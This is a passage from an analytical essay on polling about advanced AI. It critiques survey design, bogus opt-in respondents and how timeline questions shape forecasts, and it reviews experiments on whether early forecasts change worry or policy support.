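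Respondents evidently didn't just repeat what they had read, since few of them thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, despite the line about months or weeks. It's impossible to tell how much the descriptions changed the dates people gave, because everyone read them. Bryson Gillette could have measured the effect by asking a random half of the sample for dates first.

Two months earlier, the polling company Verasight had asked about a pause using a one-sentence description: a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. According to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% of 1,509 adults were in favour, slightly more than the 64% who supported a pause after the institute's long descriptions. The comparison is rough because Verasight's pause sounds milder and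 its question attributed the idea to "some experts", but it gives no sign that the institute's descriptions created the support for a pause.

Researchers at the University of Maryland also inform people before asking for an opinion, but they have respondents judge the arguments on each side. In their questions on lethal autonomous weapons, 60% to 64% found the arguments against a treaty banning them convincing, 74% to 81% found the arguments for it convincing, and 74% ultimately favoured the treaty. Publishing these ratings lets readers check whether one side had only weak arguments. Bryson Gillette's ratings of benefits and harms allow a similar check. In that poll, 67% of adults found solving major scientific challenges a persuasive reason to develop superhuman AI, and about as many found extinction a persuasive reason not to.

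Before respondents reached the questions on regulation, they had read two descriptions and rated 25 benefits and harms. Their answers are a reasonable guide to what Americans think after giving advanced AI a few minutes' attention. Most voters have never given it that much attention, and someone who only reads a headline about it may think differently.

### People who say they know about AI

Test scores were only loosely related to how people rated their own knowledge of AI. Among high scorers, 35% claimed a working knowledge and 45% only a basic understanding. Among low scorers, 24% claimed a working knowledge, 35% a basic understanding and 13% no knowledge at all. The remaining 28% called themselves advanced or expert, or weren't sure how to describe themselves.

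On policy, self-described experts resemble the people who did badly on the test. Unrestricted development of advanced AI had the support of 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 39% of low scorers. High scorers were not among the five groups that Bryson Gillette lists as most favourable to it, so their support was at most 39%. The resemblance extends to what people expect to happen:

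| | High scorers | Low scorers | Self-described advanced or expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support unrestricted development | At most 39% | 39% | 46% |
| Expect somebody to build expert-level AI | 86% | 59% | 71% |
| Expect somebody to build superhuman AI | 77% | 54% | 59% |
| Expect something to prevent superhuman AI | 15% | 31% | 36% |

A poll that measured knowledge only by self-rating would therefore have found that people who know more about AI tend to want fewer restrictions. People who call themselves experts may simply like the technology. They often use it daily, and some earn their living from it. Enthusiasts can also know a lot about using AI without having read about deception or shutdown.

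It is also possible that many of these experts aren't experts, or weren't reading the questions. The bogus respondents found in opt-in surveys may claim whatever would qualify them for more surveys. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 opt-in respondents about four things that virtually nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station, and 18% said they had done at least one. These people were especially likely to describe themselves as Hispanic or under 30, and more likely to be men than women.

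Of the adults in Bryson Gillette's survey who accepted the development of superhuman AI under current conditions, 66% were male, 39% were aged 18 to 34, and 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge. The low band was young and disproportionately Hispanic. This doesn't prove that these respondents were bogus, since young men in technology might really be keener on AI than other people. But bogus respondents can badly distort results when they concentrate in one group. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes an opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a probability sample, the figure was 3%.

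Some of the answers on regulation are also hard to reconcile. Among low scorers, 39% supported unrestricted development when they rated it separately, but only 23% accepted superhuman AI under current conditions when they had to choose one option. So at least 16% of low scorers supported unrestricted development but chose neither of the two most permissive options. Among people who said they worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. Those who did may have been agreeing with each proposal regardless of its content.

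Trap questions like Mercer's would have helped. In Mercer's survey, 7% of respondents answered "yes" to at least ten of 15 yes/no questions, which hardly anyone could do truthfully. Removing everyone who fell for a trap cut this share to 1%. Bryson Gillette mentions no such checks in its account of its methods. Traps don't catch everybody, though, and some other kinds of attention check confuse honest respondents.

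### Whether knowledge makes people cautious

Teaching people about AI may make them more cautious, but the survey can't establish that it would, because high and low scorers differ in more than knowledge. A reader could easily draw that conclusion anyway, because Bryson Gillette credits high scorers with "a healthy skepticism of advanced AI" and the institute recommends that policymakers "educate broadly".

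Age is the most obvious difference. Nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or over, and so were 45% of those who objected to superhuman AI. Older people might score well because they answer surveys carefully and object to superhuman AI because they are wary of new technology, without either causing the other. Education is a less likely explanation, because high scorers were better educated than other adults but people who objected to superhuman AI were not. Sex may hide part of the connection between scoring well and objecting, because women were more likely to object but the high scorers included slightly more men.

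People could also learn about AI because they are worried about it. Of the high scorers, 59% often thought about AI's long-term effects on society, and half were very concerned about them. Someone already anxious about AI has a reason to read about it, and will come across reports of deceptive models sooner than someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals.

Seventy per cent of low scorers were concerned about AI's long-term effects, and their two most popular approaches were heavily regulated development and an immediate pause. Low and high scorers differed more clearly over whom to trust to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. From a list of bodies, low scorers most often chose the technology companies building it, while high scorers preferred international scientific organisations. If knowledge does change opinions, it may reduce trust in the companies more than it increases support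 for rules.

Bryson Gillette could test some of these explanations with the answers it already has, by comparing high and low scorers of the same age and recalculating the scores without the questions on deception and shutdown. If the 31-point gap on extinction remained after both changes, it would be much harder to attribute to who took the test or how the firm scored it.

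## When people expect advanced AI to arrive

Depending on the survey, the public expects advanced AI within a few years, in the late 2030s, or never. At the early end, half of American adults in a Future of Life Institute poll expected superhuman AI within five years. If people generally see the danger but think it is far away, the surveys with later dates should better reflect what the public expects. Four surveys that asked about timing in different ways show how much of the disagreement comes from the questions.

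### Four ways of asking

*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a survey that YouGov ran in June 2018 for the Center for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford University. YouGov matched its 2,000 American respondents to census data on age, sex, race and education. Respondents read that "high-level machine intelligence" exists when machines can perform "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". They then rated the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years, or answered "I don't know". The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* also fits a curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves, which gives a 50% chance by 2026.

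In a survey of 1,099 American adults from online panels between May and July 2023, the Sentience Institute asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI and superintelligence would arrive, without defining these terms (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). The question began, "If you had to guess, how many years from now do you think that", and respondents could enter a number, say the event had already happened, or say it never would. Excluding those who answered "never", the median was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

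Swedes were much more doubtful. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to a survey run between June and October 2024, and 1,026 responded, online or on paper. Only 28.4% thought AI would produce machines able to do "all types of jobs as well as humans". Those who did were then asked when they expected this to happen, and chose one of six periods ranging from less than a year to more than 20 years.

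Among respondents to Fors Connolly and colleagues' survey who expected AGI, the median answer was 11 to 15 years, and nearly half chose ten years or less. Only 5.4% of all respondents, about a fifth of those who expected AGI, chose more than 20 years. The paper's abstract contradicts these figures by describing the public as expecting AGI "beyond 20 years".

The most recent of the four surveys was conducted in April and May 2026 and reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, typically in the top 2% for accuracy, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The public's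 median forecast was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The institute's summary does not give the number of public respondents.

| Survey | What respondents had to date | Form of answer | Public's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, US, 2018 | Machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years, or "I don't know" | 54%, 70% and 88% |
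| Anthis and colleagues, US, 2023 | "AGI" and "superintelligence", undefined | Number of years, "already" or "never" | 2 and 5 years, without "never" |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, Sweden, 2024 | Computers or robots as good as humans at all types of jobs | Will or will not happen, then a period | Will not happen (11–15 years among the 28% who disagreed) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI succeeding at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | Year | 2037 |

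### Where "never" and "not sure" go

The median date in a survey depends heavily on how the pollster treats people who don't give one. Suppose a pollster asks ten people how many years away advanced AI is. Five answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 years, three say "never" and two are not sure. The median is 5 years if the pollster counts only the five who gave a number, but 15 years if the pollster also counts the "never" answers as later than any date.

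| Treatment of the ten answers | Median |
|---|---|
| Leave out "never" and "not sure" | 5 years |
| Leave out "never", and give the unsure the average of the five dates | 7.6 years |
| Count "never" as later than any date, and leave out "not sure" | 15 years |
| Count "never", and suppose the unsure would have said one year | 7.5 years |
| Count "never", and suppose the unsure would have said "never" | Over 20 years, with no upper limit |

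All of these numbers are calculated correctly. But the five-year median describes only the people who expect advanced AI and are willing to guess when it will arrive. A headline that "the public expects advanced AI in five years" would attribute that view to five people who did not express it.

Leaving out "never" answers changes the median more when more people give them. If a share *n* of respondents answers "never", the median for everyone is the date by which a share 0.5/(1 − *n*) of the others expect the event. In the Sentience Institute's main 2023 survey, 10% said that AI would never be sentient. If a similar share said "never" about AGI, the true median would be the date by which 56% of the others expected it, which is probably not much later than two years. But the Sentience Institute overstates its results when it describes these medians as what "the median U.S. adult expects".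 In Sweden, 71.6% said "will not", so the median respondent expects no such machines, and the whole sample has no median date.

Published expert forecasts can also leave out the possibility that advanced AI never arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. The 2050 figure excludes the 20% chance that this doesn't happen before 2100. With that chance included, the median becomes the year by which the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That forecast gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, so the median would move to about the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

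The best-known figure from 2018, a median 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, comes from the 13% of respondents who answered "don't know." According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, its researchers replaced those answers with the average of the others, which for 2028 was 54%. They also converted each range on the slider to a fixed value, such as 50% for answers between 40% and 60%, and 70% for answers between 60% and 80%, so nobody who gave an opinion could have been recorded as 54%. Among people who did answer, the median was in the 40–60% range, so the correction is small. The full results in the Center's *Appendix B* are more informative. They show that 39% of adults thought the chance was above 60%, 27% thought it was below 40%, and 20% chose the middle range.

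### What respondents think they are dating

The Sentience Institute's respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, which suggests that they did not understand AGI as researchers do. Researchers usually mean a system at least about as capable as a person, so AGI shouldn't arrive before human-level AI. In the summer of 2023, people who had just heard of ChatGPT might reasonably have taken "artificial general intelligence" to mean AI in general, or a chatbot that can talk about anything. The median of two years for AGI may therefore describe something much less capable than what worries researchers.

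The Sentience Institute deliberately left the terms undefined, to record how people intuitively understood them. That is legitimate, but it makes comparisons with experts unreliable. The institute compares the public's estimate of two years with a forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, where users expected AGI in August 2032. It also acknowledges that Metaculus users expected a weaker version of AGI by October 2026. Whether the public expects AGI sooner than these forecasters or at roughly the same time depends on which version people had in mind.

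A definition can introduce a different problem if people reject it for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. The Swedish question required machines to do "all types of jobs as well as humans", which someone might rule out because they can't imagine a robot as a priest or a judge, however intelligent it is. Zhang and Dafoe's definition covered only "almost all" economically relevant tasks, and told respondents to ignore work that law or custom reserves for humans, such as jury duty. Only 7% of their respondents gave such machines less than a 40% chance of existing within fifty years, while 72% of Swedes ruled out machines that could do every job. The countries and years differ, but the wording probably explains part of the gap, because Swedes in 2024, after two years of ChatGPT, are unlikely to have been ten times as sceptical about AI's abilities as Americans in 2018.

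In the Swedish survey, more people also expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that could do all jobs (28.4%). At least some respondents must have believed that AI could escape human control without being able to do every job, such as nursing. The 28.4% is therefore a poor measure of how many Swedes expect advanced AI.

Wording affects experts' answers too. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable until 2116. The Swedish question resembles the one about occupations, and Fors Connolly and colleagues accept that this may have made their respondents more sceptical.

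The same result weakens Zhang and Dafoe's claim that different definitions were unlikely to explain why the American public expected high-level machine intelligence 35 years earlier than experts did. The public expected it by 2026, while experts surveyed in 2016, who had been given a stricter definition, expected it by 2061. Among the researchers surveyed in 2023, wording alone made a difference of 69 years. Zhang and Dafoe also cite a 2017 pilot survey in which Americans gave similarly early dates, but that pilot defined human-level AI by comparison with "an average human being", so it didn't test the stricter definition.

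Experts have also come to expect advanced AI sooner. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, researchers' median date was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. Americans whose forecasts seemed too early in 2018 would therefore have seemed less so by 2023, even if their forecasts had not changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by asking the public and experts about the same milestone at the same time. Of the four, its result is the best evidence that the public expects slower progress than experts do. But the milestone is narrow, because a model can complete a day's programming without being able to run a company or outwit its developers. The public's estimate of 2037 for that milestone is therefore not its date for AGI. The institute's summary reports AGI dates only for experts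 and superforecasters.

The public expects AI to take until 2037 to do eight-hour tasks, which is surprisingly late given its forecast for 2026. When the survey started, the best model could do tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was three hours, close to the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. That forecast implies a doubling in about eight months. At that pace, the further 1.4 doublings needed to reach eight hours would take until around the end of 2027. If AI doesn't reach eight hours until 2037, each of those doublings will take about seven years.

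Experts' forecasts also imply a slowdown, but a much milder one. Some members of the public may have good reasons to expect progress to stall, and the typical answers to the two questions may come from different people. But the public's answers would also fit a tendency to misjudge exponential growth, which *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests people have. They could extend a trend by eight months fairly well but fail to realise how soon it would pass eight hours. The public's forecast for the end of 2026 came true early. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could do tasks of three hours and six minutes.

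### Asking for a guess, a verdict or a probability

People asked how many years from now something will happen may assume that it will happen, which can strongly affect their answers. The Sentience Institute's main 2023 survey asked 1,169 people about sentient AI in two ways. When asked how many years it would take, 10% said "never", 20% said that AI was already sentient, and the rest gave a number. When asked whether AI could ever be sentient, with "not sure" as an option, 24% said no, 38% were not sure, and 38% said yes. At least half of the respondents therefore gave a date for sentient AI, or said it already existed, but did not say yes when asked whether it was possible.

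Respondents to the Swedish survey first had to say whether AI this capable would ever arrive, and only then could they give a date. They had no "don't know" option, so anyone without an opinion could choose the less dramatic "will not" or leave the question blank. Of the 1,026 respondents, 88 gave no usable answer. Some of the 72% who chose "will not" are probably closer to the "don't know" answer in Zhang and Dafoe's survey than to a firm belief that AI will never be that capable.

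This explains much of the difference between the American and Swedish results. Many people seem to have no settled view of whether advanced AI will arrive, and give an early date when a question assumes it will and answer "no" when a question invites doubt. It would be misleading to describe these people as having either long or short timelines.

Pollsters can also ask for the probability that AI will arrive by a given year, or for the year by which it will have a given probability of arriving. The format doesn't always affect the answers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used both to ask AI researchers and members of the public about AI with subjective experience, and found no significant difference in the median forecasts between formats or between groups. When asked for a year, both groups gave 2030 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance. For a 90% chance, the public gave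 2075 and the researchers gave 2100.

The Sentience Institute's respondents had expected sentient AI in five years, or around 2028. Sentience and subjective experience are similar ideas, so the question format probably explains part of the two-decade gap between that date and the later one for subjective experience. People asked to guess a number of years can give the first date that seems possible. Asking them for separate dates for a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance makes them distinguish "possible" from "likely". The date given for a 10% chance in that format was 2030, close to the institute's 2028.

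Asking people about several time horizons together can make them seem more sensitive to time than they are. Every respondent in the 2018 survey saw all three horizons for high-level machine intelligence, and the share who rated it more than 60% likely rose from 39% for 10 years to 58% for 20 and 68% for 50. Zhang and Dafoe also ran an experiment in which each person saw a statement that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, with only one time horizon. Agreement was 21% for 10 years, 22% for 20 and 22% for 50. People may expect the same balance of jobs in 2028 and 2068, or they may have paid little attention to the date because they had no other date to compare it with.

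Answer options also limit what a survey can find. In the Swedish survey, someone expecting human-level machines in 2046 and someone expecting them in 2150 would both have chosen "more than 20 years". Five of the six periods lay within 20 years, which may have led unsure respondents to think a date in that range was normal. An open question such as the Sentience Institute's gives no such hint, but a few people may enter enormous numbers, so medians are safer than averages. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the public's average date for a 50% chance was 2179, more than a century later than its median.

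### Expecting the technology and expecting disaster

People can expect advanced AI soon without seeing any danger in it, or expect AI to cause serious harm long before it matches humans. Surveys on timing mostly ask when the technology will arrive, and their questions about harm often don't specify a time frame.

Zhang and Dafoe asked how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity if people developed it "one day". Only 12% chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and another 22% thought it would be bad on balance. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 48% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", but that statement also gave no date. In Rethink Priorities' poll that spring, 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The 48% figure therefore doesn't mean that half of Americans expected extinction within a few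 years, even alongside a five-year median for superintelligence.

The people who expect the fastest progress are not always the most worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, superforecasters gave the earliest date for eight-hour tasks and the public gave the latest. Yet 70% of superforecasters thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

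Fors Connolly and colleagues did ask for dates for several kinds of harm, as well as for the technology:

| Share of Swedes expecting it | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large increase in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Machines as good as humans at all jobs | 13% | 15% | 72% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 25% | 66% |

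Twice as many Swedes expected mass unemployment within ten years as expected machines that could do every job by then. Many therefore expected severe harm from AI soon without expecting advanced AI that soon, so a campaigner who finds people worried about the next decade can't assume they fear losing control of a superintelligence.

The bottom row is the most direct test of whether people see the danger but think it is distant. Most Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence thought it was more than ten years away. A quarter of Swedes gave that answer, more than twice as many as expected it sooner. But two-thirds of Swedes said it would never happen, and an earlier date would matter little to them.

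Swedes who expected machines to match humans early also tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence early, with a correlation of 0.70 among those who gave dates for both. Part of this is probably a general tendency to choose early or late dates, since even the dates for medical breakthroughs and uncontrollable superintelligence had a correlation of 0.42. The rest may mean that when people come to expect capable machines sooner, they also expect to lose control of them sooner, but a survey taken once can't show whether one belief changes the other.

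## Telling people that AI will arrive sooner

People who publicise early forecasts for advanced AI to build support for regulation assume that those who expect AI sooner will worry more and want governments to do more. Menon and Zhang (2025) tested this assumption with forecasts of job loss in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups each read a forecast that "transformative AI" would cost people their jobs by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). The control group received no timeline.

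According to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release from Menon's university, UC Merced, in all three texts experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Respondents then estimated when their own jobs and other people's would be automated, and said how confident they were in those dates. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone), limits on automation and public money for retraining. The policy questions do not measure willingness to act.

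### What the forecasts changed

Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of these three policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences.

The combined result measures the effect of reading any of the forecasts rather than an early one, since a third of those readers were told 2060. Reading that experts expect AI to replace nurses and software engineers may be worrying whatever the year. Isolating the effect of the date requires comparing readers of the three texts, and those who read that AI was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was distant.

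The paper's abstract gives no effect sizes or intervals, but the sample size indicates roughly how large an effect the experiment could have missed. Four equal groups would have 610 people each. If opinion on a yes/no question is evenly split, the margin of error for a difference between two such groups is 5.6 percentage points. Menon and Zhang therefore could not have distinguished a rise of three or four points in support for a basic income from chance. Combining the three forecast groups reduces the margin to 4.6 points, so a 5-point rise in concern could be significant in the combined comparison but not in any of the separate ones. A larger sample would reduce the margin further. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for an experiment on the politics of AI, and four equal groups from a sample that size would have a margin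 of 2.6 points.

The press release is inconsistent about the main result. It opens by saying that shorter timelines made respondents "slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation", and its picture caption repeats the claim. Further down, it says that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. This matches the abstract, which is the better source for the result.

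ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* made a different mistake when it reported that the 2060 forecast "actually generated more worry" than the 2026 one. A significant result for one text but not the other doesn't show that their effects differed. If the 2060 forecast had raised worry by 6 points and the 2026 forecast by 5, only the first increase would have exceeded the margin of 5.6, yet the 1-point difference between them could easily be chance. Menon and Zhang's experiment gives no good reason to think that distant forecasts are more alarming than near ones.

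### Why a nearer date might matter

The experiment draws on construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. In this theory, people think about distant events in general terms and about near events in concrete detail. A nurse who reads that AI could do her job by 2060 might think vaguely about the future of work, but if the date were 2026, she might think about her mortgage. Concrete harm should worry people more and so make them want more protection.

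In the theory, events can feel distant because they are far in the future, happen far away, affect strangers or seem unlikely. An early forecast can therefore make an event feel closer in time but also seem less likely, and so more distant in that respect. Menon and Zhang suggest that something like this happened in their experiment, and that the 2060 forecast may have worried people because it was more believable than a claim of imminent disruption. They didn't test how credible respondents found each forecast, so this remains a guess.

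Even a believable early date might not increase support for a policy, and it could make people more worried and less enthusiastic about the policies on offer. Construal level theory also holds that people judge distant plans mainly by how desirable they are, and near ones more by whether they are practical. Someone might like the principle of a basic income for 2060 but ask who would pay for it in 2026. Similarly, someone who has just read that AI will replace programmers, teachers and nurses within two years could reasonably wonder what anyone should retrain as.

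Menon and Zhang place their result in a larger literature, which finds that making a risk feel closer doesn't necessarily increase support for policies against it. That literature includes three earlier experiments by Zhang, summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2019) at Harvard, in which making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers. It also didn't reduce their opposition to globalization, as it might have if they had begun to blame machines instead of foreign competition for lost jobs.

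Climate researchers have tried more personal messages. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), an experiment with 1,654 people, some participants received messages from the perspective of a future person or a future child. The future-person message lowered the perceived likelihood of a desirable future by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.21 to 0.62), and the future-child message lowered it by 0.30 points (0.09 to 0.51). The messages made people less hopeful but barely changed how likely they thought an undesirable future was. It isn't obvious that less hopeful people would support climate policies more, since participants who felt more positive about the desirable future supported such policies more strongly.

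### When a text barely changes what people believe

A forecast can fail to increase support for a policy because people don't believe the forecast, or because they believe it but don't think the date matters. Suppose a text makes people expect AI *d* years sooner on average, and each year sooner raises support for the policy by *b* percentage points. If the text works only by changing the expected date, and each year counts equally, its effect on support is *d* × *b*, which is close to zero if either number is.

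As a made-up example, suppose people on average expect AI to cause mass job loss in 2040, and then read a forecast of 2026. If they distrust the forecast and move only a tenth of the way towards it, they expect job loss 1.4 years sooner than before. If they largely accept it and move six-tenths of the way, they expect it 8.4 years sooner. The last column of the table shows how often an experiment with 610 people per group would find a significant difference from the control group.

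| Invented case | Years sooner (*d*) | Points per year (*b*) | True effect | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers distrust the forecast, and the date matters to them | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 points | 8% |
| Readers accept the forecast, but the date doesn't matter to them | 8.4 | 0 | 0 points | 5% |
| Readers accept the forecast, and the date matters to them | 8.4 | 1 | 8.4 points | Over 80% |

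The first two cases would nearly always produce the same null result, but a campaigner should draw opposite conclusions from them. More convincing evidence for an early date could raise support considerably in the first case, while no evidence about dates would help in the second.

A researcher can tell the two cases apart by measuring *d* and dividing the effect on support by it. Suppose the measured effect on support is exactly zero, with a margin of 5.6 points. If the text brought the expected date forward by 8.4 years, *b* is at most 5.6/8.4, or about 0.7 points per year. Even expecting AI ten years sooner would then raise support by no more than about 7 points. If the text brought the date forward by only 1.4 years, *b* could be as high as 4 points per year, and expecting AI ten years sooner could raise support by 40 points. It could also lower support by 40 points. The experiment would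 have shown almost nothing about whether the belief matters. (The true ranges are wider still, because *d* is an estimate too.)

Menon and Zhang did ask respondents when they expected job losses, and their texts seem to have changed the answers little. According to one passage in UC Merced's press release, shorter timelines "did not meaningfully alter" views on when job losses would occur. According to another, respondents who had read about the rapid development of AI models predicted that automation "might come somewhat sooner". Menon and Zhang comment that people "don't dramatically revise their expectations". These descriptions suggest that *d* was small and that the experiment resembles the first case in the table at least as much as the second. The experiment is good evidence that a short text with an early date won't increase support for a basic income, but weak evidence about what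 people would want if they came to expect mass job loss within two years.

Worry could still affect policy preferences, even though the texts increased concern without a detectable increase in support for new policies. The press release calls the increase in concern modest, and the same multiplication applies. If the texts made an extra 5% of people worried, and becoming worried made three in ten of them support limits on automation, support would rise by 1.5 points, which Menon and Zhang could not have detected.

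The texts may have had so little effect partly because the subject was old. Pollsters have asked Americans about workplace automation since the 1950s, and the National Science Foundation ran eight surveys between 1983 and 2003 that asked whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated, according to GovAI's *Trend across time*. People who have heard such warnings for decades have little reason to change their minds over one more. Many may also have expected AI early already. In the Sentience Institute's survey from the summer of 2023, the median estimate for artificial general intelligence was two years away, in 2025. If respondents had in mind the same technology as the 2026 forecast, that forecast would have given the typical respondent no reason to expect it sooner.

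An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose half of the readers expect mass job loss in 2026 and half in 2034. A forecast of 2030 that moves everyone halfway towards it makes the first half expect job loss two years later and the second half two years sooner, so *d* is zero even though every reader has changed their mind. This could happen in practice. Arntz and colleagues found something similar in experiments on what they call "automation angst". Giving respondents scientific information that automation has no net effect on employment reduced concern on average, but the effects depended on what people had believed before, and some groups changed their policy preferences in opposite directions. Comparing the 2026 and 2060 texts avoids part of this problem, because readers who moved a tenth of the way towards the forecast they read would end up 3.4 years apart, whatever they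 had believed before.

The formula also assumes that a text influences support only through the expected date, but other effects could offset that one. In the climate experiment, the future-child message was associated with slightly lower policy support, by 0.18 points (0.03 to 0.32), after adjusting for how people judged the two futures. Perhaps some people found the message manipulative. An AI forecast could similarly lead readers to expect AI sooner but also to distrust the experts who want regulation, and the two effects could cancel out.

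A better experiment would use a more persuasive text and measure each step separately. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes such a design for science funding. Participants worked with an AI writing tool on a scenario in which they waited 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. One comparison group read a moving story about a girl whose cancer was cured, and another used the same tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers measured how close the issue felt and what people thought of the policy, and planned in advance to test whether the first explained the second.

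Such a test can make closeness seem more important than it is, because researchers randomly assign only the text, not how close the issue feels afterwards. People who already care about science funding may both feel closer to the problem and support more spending.

Real events may change beliefs more than any text. Menon and Zhang call the public's expectations about automation "remarkably stable". But TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports that in Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who think AI will lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and from 63% to 73% among those under 30. These figures concern the number of jobs, not when AI will arrive, so they don't contradict the experiment, but they show that opinions about AI and work can shift within two years.

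### From job loss to extinction

Reading a short text hardly changes when people expect AI to arrive, and this finding probably applies to extinction risk too. Whether the predicted result is unemployment or extinction, the reader has to accept that AI will soon be far more capable than it seems today. People who don't believe that AI could replace nurses within two years are unlikely to believe that it could escape human control in that time.

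The date may matter more to people who believe AI could cause human extinction than to people who expect it to cause job loss. A government can introduce a basic income after people start losing their jobs, so someone who expects job loss in 2026 or 2060 may sensibly want to wait and see. Nobody can respond to extinction afterwards, so anyone who accepts the danger has a stronger reason to care about the date. Opinions on a basic income also depend partly on long-standing disagreements about taxes and welfare, which one forecast won't change. AI itself has not yet become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies, as Battiston and colleagues observe, so opinions on a pause in AI development may be easier to change.

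People also expect AI to bring economic benefits along with job losses. In an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 American adults, respondents expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). Someone with that view might fear for their own job and still oppose limits on automation. Growth would not compensate for extinction, but people who think extinction very unlikely may still accept the risk for the benefits.

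Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes a study of over 10,000 people, who were more concerned about immediate risks such as job loss, bias and disinformation than about hypothetical threats to humanity. An early forecast may still increase support for action against extinction more than it did for job loss, because it has more room to change how people see a danger that feels remote. Job loss may have responded so little because it already felt close. In 2024, nearly two-thirds of Americans already thought AI would mean fewer jobs, while in Rethink Priorities' poll a year earlier, only 22% had thought extinction from AI even moderately likely within fifty years.

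That 22% also makes the effect harder to measure. An earlier date for superhuman AI gives people a reason to fear extinction sooner only if they think such AI could cause it. If an early forecast raised support for a pause by 10 points among the 22% and had no effect on anyone else, support in the whole sample would rise by 2.2 points, and an experiment the size of Menon and Zhang's would probably produce a null result. To find the effect, a researcher would have to ask people whether they think AI could cause extinction before showing them any forecast, and recruit enough of those who say yes to analyse them separately.

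## Giving people arguments and facts about AI risk

People can learn from a forecast when advanced AI might arrive, but not why it would be dangerous. Forecasts of early arrival barely changed opinion in Menon and Zhang's experiment, which leaves open whether people would take the danger more seriously if they understood it better. In four studies, researchers gave people arguments, news or political statements about AI and recorded how they answered questions afterwards.

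AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) reports a poll in which Katja Grace and Nathan Young showed each American respondent one short written argument. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran experiments with news headlines in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. This is the study of over 10,000 people that Neuroscience News described. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston and colleagues had people read a statement by an invented politician.

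| Study | What it tried to change | What it measured | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Comprehension of one argument | Estimated probability of catastrophe | Straight after reading |
| Kestin and Soares | Comprehension of the case for extinction risk | Estimated probability, confidence, prompted agreement | After an event of about an hour |
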